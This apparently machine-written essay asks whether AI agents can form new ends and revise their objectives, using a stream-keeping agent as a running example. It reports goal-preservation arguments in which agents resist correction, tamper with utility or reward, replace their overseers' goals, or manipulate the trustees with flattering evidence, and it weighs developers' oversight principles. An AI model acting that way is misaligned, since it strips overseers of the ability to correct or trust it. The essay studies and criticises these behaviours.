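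A model's preferences also depend on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of preferences mostly stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A model that would give up ten of something in one task might give up four or twenty-five in another. People also express themselves differently in different company, but few would change how they trade off lives from one writing task to another.

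Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested where preferences can come from. They took survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently, and trained three models on eleven mixtures, from 0% to 100% of one group's answers. On questions covered in training, the models favoured the majority group's answers by more than their share of the mixture. They leaned the same way, though less strongly, on questions that the training did not cover. A model with such a leaning also passed it on when it taught another model, even though the lessons contained no questions about opinions.

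A model's preferences can therefore be stronger than those in its training data, and apply to questions that weren't in the data, without being new in any interesting sense. How well they last depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues trained a model with a strong leaning to copy a balanced set of answers, and it lost the leaning. When they instead trained it on balanced pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it kept most of the leaning. *Value Drifts* (2025) similarly found that training on such pairs often does little to change a model's values after it has learned by copying, because the two answers in a pair express similar values.

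### Preferring something and pursuing it

An expressed preference is a choice that a model makes when asked, but a final end should also sometimes affect what an agent does when it could bring that end about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for this effect in seven models. They first worked out each model's ranking of outcomes, which predicted about 94% of its further choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of other models judged the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

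The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have tried harder, since their entries won 77% of the time when the researchers simply urged them to make an effort. The sponsor's plans also mattered, because entries written for a harmful cause won only about 40% of the time against entries with no cause attached. But developers had probably trained the models to avoid the causes the researchers chose, so this result may reflect a learned aversion to harmful requests rather than a concern about the outcome.

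This is good evidence that a coherent ranking does not amount to a set of final ends, but it doesn't show that models have no final ends. A model might treat the competition as fictional, and many people who care about rivers would not write a better essay to save one. Zhou and Ackerman also mention earlier work in which models' preferences did predict what they advised people to do with donations. A model that kept working towards something across different tasks, without instructions and even when this hindered its other goals, would be more convincing evidence of a final end. Even then, researchers would have to show that the end did not come from training, which Liu and colleagues' results suggest would be difficult.

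### New mathematics and new standards

AI systems have produced new ideas in mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among *n* points on a flat surface, at most *n*^(1 + o(1)) pairs can be exactly one unit apart, where o(1) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, describes how an OpenAI model refuted this conjecture. The model used advanced results from algebraic number theory to construct sets of *n* points with *n*^(1 + *ε*) such pairs, where *ε* is only about 10⁻³⁸ but does not shrink as *n* grows. The mathematician Will Sawin soon improved the exponent to about 1.014.

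No one had produced this construction before, so the model cannot have copied it. The model built it from inherited mathematics, which counts against the idea that an agent can only reproduce what it received. This result is stronger than IMAGINE's, because no one had written a grammar that included the answer among its possibilities.

The result does not show that the model formed a new end, though. Eighty years earlier, Erdős had settled what would count as an answer, and mathematicians could check the construction against that standard without asking whether unit distances were worth counting. In Geraint Wiggins's terms, the model found something remarkable while the rules of evaluation stayed the same. The nurse had to change her rules, because restoring the stream would not have counted as doing good under her old ones.

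Mathematicians also change their minds about which questions are worth asking, and an AI system might one day do the same. It might keep returning to a kind of problem that everyone else had ignored, and be able to explain why it was interesting. Such a system would have to revise its own test of success, which observers can find hard to distinguish from a fault. If the kitchen agent began to count a raw potato as roasted, its designers would assume that ChatGPT had made another mistake. They would usually be right, but they would assume the same about an agent that had found a better standard than theirs.

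## Whether an artificial agent should change its own objectives

An agent with a definite objective would normally reject a better one, even without being designed to, because adopting it would lead to worse results by its current objective. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will therefore tend to preserve its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized his argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and showed that it depends on how the agent evaluates its future.

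### The argument for keeping one's goals

Suppose a small charity puts an AI agent in charge of the stream behind the hospital. The agent directs the contractors, and its objective is clear water. Its utility function *u* scores each possible future from 0 to 1 by how clear the water would be. The agent could rewrite its objective, replacing *u* with a function *u*′ that scores futures by how much lives in the stream. To decide whether to do so, it compares

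*EU*(keep) = Σ *P*(*h* | keep) × *u*(*h*) and *EU*(change) = Σ *P*(*h* | change) × *u*(*h*),

where *h* is a possible future and *P* is how likely the agent thinks that future is. Both sums use *u*, because *u* is the only objective the agent has when it decides.

If the agent keeps *u*, it will tell the contractors to drag out the fallen branches, and the water will score 0.9 for clarity. If it changes to *u*′, it will leave the branches for the fish, and the water will score 0.4. The agent therefore keeps *u*. Leaving the branches would score 0.8 under *u*′ and removing them only 0.3, but the agent does not use those figures.

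Everitt and colleagues compared this way of evaluating a change, which they call realistic, with two others. A hedonistic agent scores each future with whichever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present function but assumes that changing itself won't affect how it chooses later. The difference is clearest if we add another option, a function that scores every future 1. An agent with that function would have no reason to look after the stream, so we will suppose that clarity would fall to 0.2.

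| Choice | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep scoring by clarity | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score by what lives in the stream | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Give every future a score of 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function to one that is always satisfied. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that exploits a bug in its text interface to set its own utility to 1 permanently, after which it only has to prevent anyone from changing it back. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in its objective, so it might ruin that objective by accident. The realistic agent keeps its current objective because it foresees that its changed self would neglect it.

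Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, any version of itself that it creates will also choose optimally by the original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as ones that save computing time. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change would do, and it does not cover tampering with evidence. For example, a realistic chess program might keep its objective but alter the chessboard software to report wins.

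The argument does not show that the original function is worth defending. If the charity had started with *u*′, a realistic agent would have defended *u*′ just as firmly. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers specify the wrong function and later want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist.

The result resembles the first half of the continuity dilemma, that a value that follows from old values is not new. A realistic agent accepts only those changes that its old objective already favours. But such a change could still give it a new final end. Suppose a donor offers the charity an expensive filter if the agent adopts *u*′, and the filter would bring clarity to 0.95 even with the branches left in. A realistic agent would adopt *u*′ to get clear water, and would then care about fish and not about clarity. Fehige allowed that people can have the same kind of reason to change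 their desires. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent's surroundings do not respond when it changes itself. That is reasonable for a chess program, but an agent that deals with people will often meet someone who cares what its objectives are.

### When the present objective gives no answer

The comparison also assumes that *u* gives every possible future a score. The trustees are more likely to have written "keep the stream clean", which does not settle whether a stream full of leaves and young trout is clean. If *u* gives that future no score, the agent cannot calculate what it would lose by adopting a more definite objective. Several definite objectives would agree with the instruction wherever it is clear, and the instruction gives no reason to choose one over the others. But any reasonable reading rules out many actions, such as filling the stream with concrete,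 so the argument for keeping one's goals still applies to the settled part of the objective.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that all value systems are like this to a large extent. Living things evolved different ways of telling good from bad at different times and for different situations. Most of these are implicit, and according to the paper nobody could reduce them to a single utility function. Everitt and colleagues note that, at least for an agent that cannot modify itself, any way of behaving is optimal according to some utility function, namely the one that gives full marks for exactly that behavior. A defender of utility functions could therefore reply that one always exists, but such a function only records what the agent does, so it can't help an agent that has not yet decided what to do about the leaves.

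Uncertainty has a different effect. Suppose the agent's objective is to do what the trustees wanted, and it thinks there is a 60% chance that they wanted clear water and a 40% chance that they wanted a living stream. Using the earlier scores, its options are worth:

- 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 if it removes the branches;
- 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56 if it leaves them;
- 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86 if it asks the trustees and does what they say.

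Asking people what they want is worth up to 0.20 more to the agent than acting on its best guess. If they tell the agent that they wanted a living stream, it will behave as though its objective had changed, although it has only learned what the objective was.

An agent that simply wants clear water until somebody overwrites its function would behave very differently. It expects 0.9 if it doesn't listen to the trustees. If it listens, it expects 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, because there is a 40% chance they will make it stop caring about clarity. So it has a reason not to listen. Everitt and colleagues warn of this problem for methods that teach an agent its values by changing its utility function as it learns, since a realistic agent would want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

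The agent that asks is safer, but it still has a fixed end, which is to do what the trustees wanted. It would resist losing that end for the same reason the other agent resists losing the goal of clear water. It will also stop asking once it is certain what the trustees wanted, even if it is wrong.

### When the world turns out to be different

An agent's objective can also stop making sense when the agent changes its ontology, or its model of what exists in the world. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If it then learns quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent can't keep its old objective unchanged, because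 that objective gives no scores to the states the new model describes.

De Blanc proposed translating the agent's objective from its old model, *O*₀, to its new one, *O*₁. The objective is a utility function *U* defined on the states of *O*₀. The agent looks for a map *φ* from each state in *O*₁ to the states in *O*₀ that it most resembles, with a probability for each. It can then score a new state by applying *φ* and then *U*. To find *φ*, the agent also looks for a second map from *O*₀ to *O*₁, and chooses the pair of maps that lets each model most accurately match the other's predictions about the effects of actions and about what the agent will see.

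He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten attempts, a simple search program produced this map:

| Place in the five-place corridor | Matching place in the four-place corridor |
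|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The translated objective gives a score of 1 to the fifth place and 0 to all the others, so the agent should go to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect.

The method does less well with a different goal. Suppose the agent's original goal was to stand in the third of the four places. According to the same map, the fourth of the five places now scores 1 and the third only about ½, so the agent should stand one step from the right-hand end. That is correct if the programmer wanted the agent next to the end, but wrong if the programmer wanted it outside the third door. The two goals picked out the same place in the old model, and nothing in the structure of either model shows which one the programmer meant.

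De Blanc described his method as ad hoc, and it works only for small models of a certain kind. One could avoid the problem by defining the objective in terms of what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, since that does not change when the model does. He thought this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and an agent might learn to manipulate the signal. He also observed that people go through such crises and suggested finding out how they reinterpret their values.

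The stream agent might face a similar crisis. Suppose its first model divided everything in the stream into water and dirt, and the agent then learned some ecology. Its new model describes sediment, algae, rotting wood and the insects that live on it, but has no category of dirt. The agent has to decide what "clean" now means, and its old objective cannot rank the possible answers. It has some guidance, though, because a good translation of the old objective into the new model should agree with the original about oil and shopping trolleys.

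In all these cases, the agent can adopt a different objective without acting against the one it had. But it may not reason well in doing so, and the objective it adopts may not contain anything new. For example, the argument for keeping one's goals also wouldn't apply to an agent that chose at random among the possible meanings of "clean".

### Interpreting, correcting and replacing an objective

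An agent that departs from the literal words of an objective may be interpreting, correcting or replacing it, and the difference matters to what the agent should be allowed to do. Suppose the trustees told the stream agent to keep the stream clean.

In October leaves fall into the water. The agent decides that bottles count as dirt and leaves do not, so the contractors take out only the bottles. The agent is interpreting its instruction, since the instruction did not mention leaves and a stream without bottles satisfies it. This is specification in Richardson's sense.

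The trustees also set a limit on how cloudy the water may be, because they believed clear water was best for the fish. The agent finds that it can stay within the limit only by removing the branches where young fish shelter. If it proposes a higher limit, it is correcting the instruction, since allowing cloudier water would serve the trustees' purpose in setting the limit. They can confirm this fairly easily, because they know why they chose it.

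The following year the agent concludes that diverting most of the stream's water to a marsh upstream would do more good, because rare birds could breed there. The stream would nearly dry up. The agent may be right about the marsh, but it can't find this objective in what the trustees wrote or in their reasons for writing it. If it adopted the objective, it would be replacing theirs.

An agent can make almost any replacement look like a correction by describing the original purpose in general enough terms. The trustees presumably wanted to help wildlife, and the marsh would help wildlife more. They also presumably wanted to do some good, in which case the agent could sell the pumps and give the money to a hospital in another country. One way to tell a correction from a replacement is to ask whether the trustees would agree to the change once they knew the relevant facts. They would accept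 the higher limit once they learned where young fish shelter, but they might know everything about the marsh and still prefer the stream. This test is imperfect because people do not always know why they wanted something, but it gives the agent a good reason to ask the trustees before it diverts any water.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) explains why replacing an objective matters even when the new one is good. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It distinguishes the entity that sets goals from the system it uses to achieve them, and allows that goals may be vague or unstated. An agent that interprets the trustees' instruction is filling in the details of a goal they set, but if it diverts the water on its own initiative, they no longer set the goal, even if they come to like the marsh. Control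 on this account also includes the ability to reset goals, so the trustees would lose it to an agent that refused to let them correct its objective, as well as to one that replaced the objective itself.

### What two developers want from their models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants them to have, and uses it in training. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of it, treat ethics as more like an unsolved problem in physics than a settled code. They do not want to limit the model to its makers' moral understanding, and they hope that where Claude "sees further and more truly" than they do, it can help them see better too.

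For now, though, they want the model to defer heavily to their guidance. It should follow its own ethics instead mainly where deferring would risk a flagrant and serious wrong of a kind that senior staff would readily recognise. They also give human oversight a higher priority than the model's other values. The model may object, and may refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent. But if people with the proper authority want to stop it, retrain it or shut it down, it should not resist by lying, sabotage or escape. It also should not influence its own training or adjust its own values without permission.

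Askell and Carlsmith defend this priority by comparing what could go wrong. If a model has good values and also accepts oversight, people lose little. If it has bad values and accepts oversight, they can still prevent a disaster. A model with good values that did not accept oversight might cause no harm, but its makers would have been lucky, since they can't yet verify its values. We can put this as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the model's values are bad, *L* the loss that oversight would then prevent, and *c* the cost of making a good model defer. Oversight is worth having if

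*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

If *L* is 1,000 and *c* is 10, this holds whenever *p* is more than about 1%. The argument is persuasive as long as nobody can check a model's values well enough to bring *p* below that level. It is weaker if the overseers have bad values, because *L* is then smaller and *c* may be much larger. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that a model which always submitted to control would be only as good as the people controlling it, and they want Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

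A common objection is that a model given ethical views and then asked not to act on them might conclude that it had to evade oversight for the greater good. If a model were built only to follow instructions, people could treat any failure to cooperate as a warning sign, but a model with ethical views might refuse for good reasons or bad ones. Askell and Carlsmith reply that the model should value oversight for its own sake, so that its cooperation does not depend on accepting their argument. They also want it to treat a persuasive case for crossing one of its absolute limits as a sign that something has gone wrong. These precautions are sensible if the training works. Askell and Carlsmith admit that this is uncertain, and that they are uncomfortable asking a model to act in a way that its ethics might ultimately reject.

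Askell and Carlsmith hope the model will examine these values and come to endorse them as its own. As with Robert Owen's villagers, such endorsement would be rather weak evidence that the values were good. They would learn more from considered disagreement, which they say they want to hear.

OpenAI relies more on what people intend. Its Model Spec is a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) says that models must exercise judgment in situations their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". The other four core values are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency,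 and care. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), the new version also adds a principle of cooperating when people monitor, correct or stop a model.

This leaves plenty of room to interpret instructions and some to suggest corrections, but people still choose the goals. In an earlier explanation, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It reasoned that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for a very large number of people.

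Critics can object that people often intend foolish or harmful things, and that a faithful agent will help with them. OpenAI answers that its firm safety boundaries apply whatever a user intends. Within those boundaries, the company accepts that some people will disagree with the result in particular cases, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Another problem is that people's intentions don't cover every case. The trustees had no intention about leaves, or about a choice between the stream and the marsh. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If so, a model will have to work out for itself much of what faithfulness requires.

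The two companies differ less in practice than in their language. Both would want the stream agent to tell the trustees about the marsh and leave the water where it was until they decided. Anthropic says more openly that a model might be right about such a question when its makers are wrong.

### Roles, persons and legitimate change

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), reject an assumption behind much of this debate, that aligning an AI system means matching it to somebody's preferences. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that a rational agent need not maximise a single utility function. They propose that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. The stream agent would then try to be a good river-keeper by a standard negotiated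 with the trustees, the anglers and the people who live downstream.

This suits an agent whose objective is vague, because a role can guide interpretation in cases that nobody foresaw. People who disagree about what is valuable may also disagree about what a river-keeper should do, but they often find it easier to agree on a role than on a whole set of values. An angler and a birdwatcher who want different things from the stream can both accept that its keeper should publish the water readings and consult them before changing the flow. It is harder to see how the agent could improve on a poor standard. It could argue for a better one, but the people affected would have to adopt it.

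In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if people create AI systems that deserve as much moral consideration as human beings, they should give them self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those their designers would impose. They are particularly concerned about designing such systems to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their makers. A conscious probe that was delighted to plunge into the sun for the sake of science would not complain, because its makers had designed it that way.

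Many people would object that an agent free to explore other values might adopt terrible ones, and that a powerful agent could then do great harm. Schwitzgebel's argument applies only to AI systems that are persons in the moral sense, so people who cannot safely allow them this freedom can avoid wronging them by not creating them. He and Garza also advise against creating systems whose moral status is unclear. This answer is reasonable in principle, but developers may already have gone too far to follow the advice. Askell and Carlsmith describe Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain and acknowledge that they may be imposing restrictions they would regret if they could verify its trustworthiness. The charity wrongs nobody by fixing a model's objectives if the model is not a person. If it is one, *c* in the inequality above should also include what the model itself loses by deferring.

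Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem* (2023) is mainly about how AI systems might alter human values. She argues that whether a change in a person's values is legitimate depends largely on whether the person was able to direct it. AI systems could therefore do harm by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones, for example by holding people to the preferences they used to have.

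This test is difficult to apply to the agent's own values. A person who changes her mind already has a standpoint from which to accept or resist the change, but a model in training may have none until the training gives it one. Developers could still improve the process by explaining a change to a model that already has some values, asking for its objections, and recording what they altered. This would at least be closer to persuading the model than to changing its values without regard for its views.

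Ammann's concern also applies to the trustees. If the agent may divert the water once they approve, it has a reason to obtain their approval. It could show them the evidence and let them visit the marsh, or it could send them only flattering pictures of the marsh for six months, until they lost interest in the stream. They would agree in both cases, but in the second their agreement would give the agent no real authority.

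### Holding a view and having the authority to act on it

A junior doctor may discover that her hospital's rule about a drug is mistaken. Being right, even for excellent reasons, does not by itself entitle her to ignore the rule on a ward round. Similarly, an artificial agent may reason its way to a new view of the good without being entitled to act on it. The quality of its thinking determines whether it reached the view by reasoning, but whether it may act on the view depends on who bears the risk, who can check the reasoning and what the agent has agreed or been instructed to do.

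Askell and Carlsmith treat acting on a harmful conclusion as more serious than exploring or discussing it, and most of their reasons for caution concern action. A model may know little about the wider situation, and it often can't verify what people tell it or consult a colleague. Someone may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. Many copies of the model may repeat the same mistake, and a series of plausible steps may lead it to a harmful conclusion. These reasons don't imply that the model's moral reasoning is worse than a person's, and Askell and Carlsmith expect to allow it more independence as people develop better ways of establishing trust.

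The distinction still allows the agent to have ends as well as opinions. Having an end involves pursuing it, so an agent that thought the marsh mattered but never did anything about it would hardly have the marsh as an end. But diverting the river is only one way to pursue that end. The agent could also collect evidence, make proposals, answer the trustees' objections and raise the matter again next year. People with little authority often pursue their ends this way, and some eventually succeed.

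Restricting an agent to argument has a more serious drawback, because people often learn what is worth wanting by trying it, as the nurse did. If the agent can never act on a new view, it will have less chance to discover that the view was wrong, and so will everyone else. The trustees could allow a small trial, such as sending a twentieth of the water to the marsh for one summer, while keeping control of the sluice. They would want to decide beforehand how to judge success. They could count the birds, but if the agent's idea of what makes a place worth looking after is new to them, they may not yet know what else to look for.
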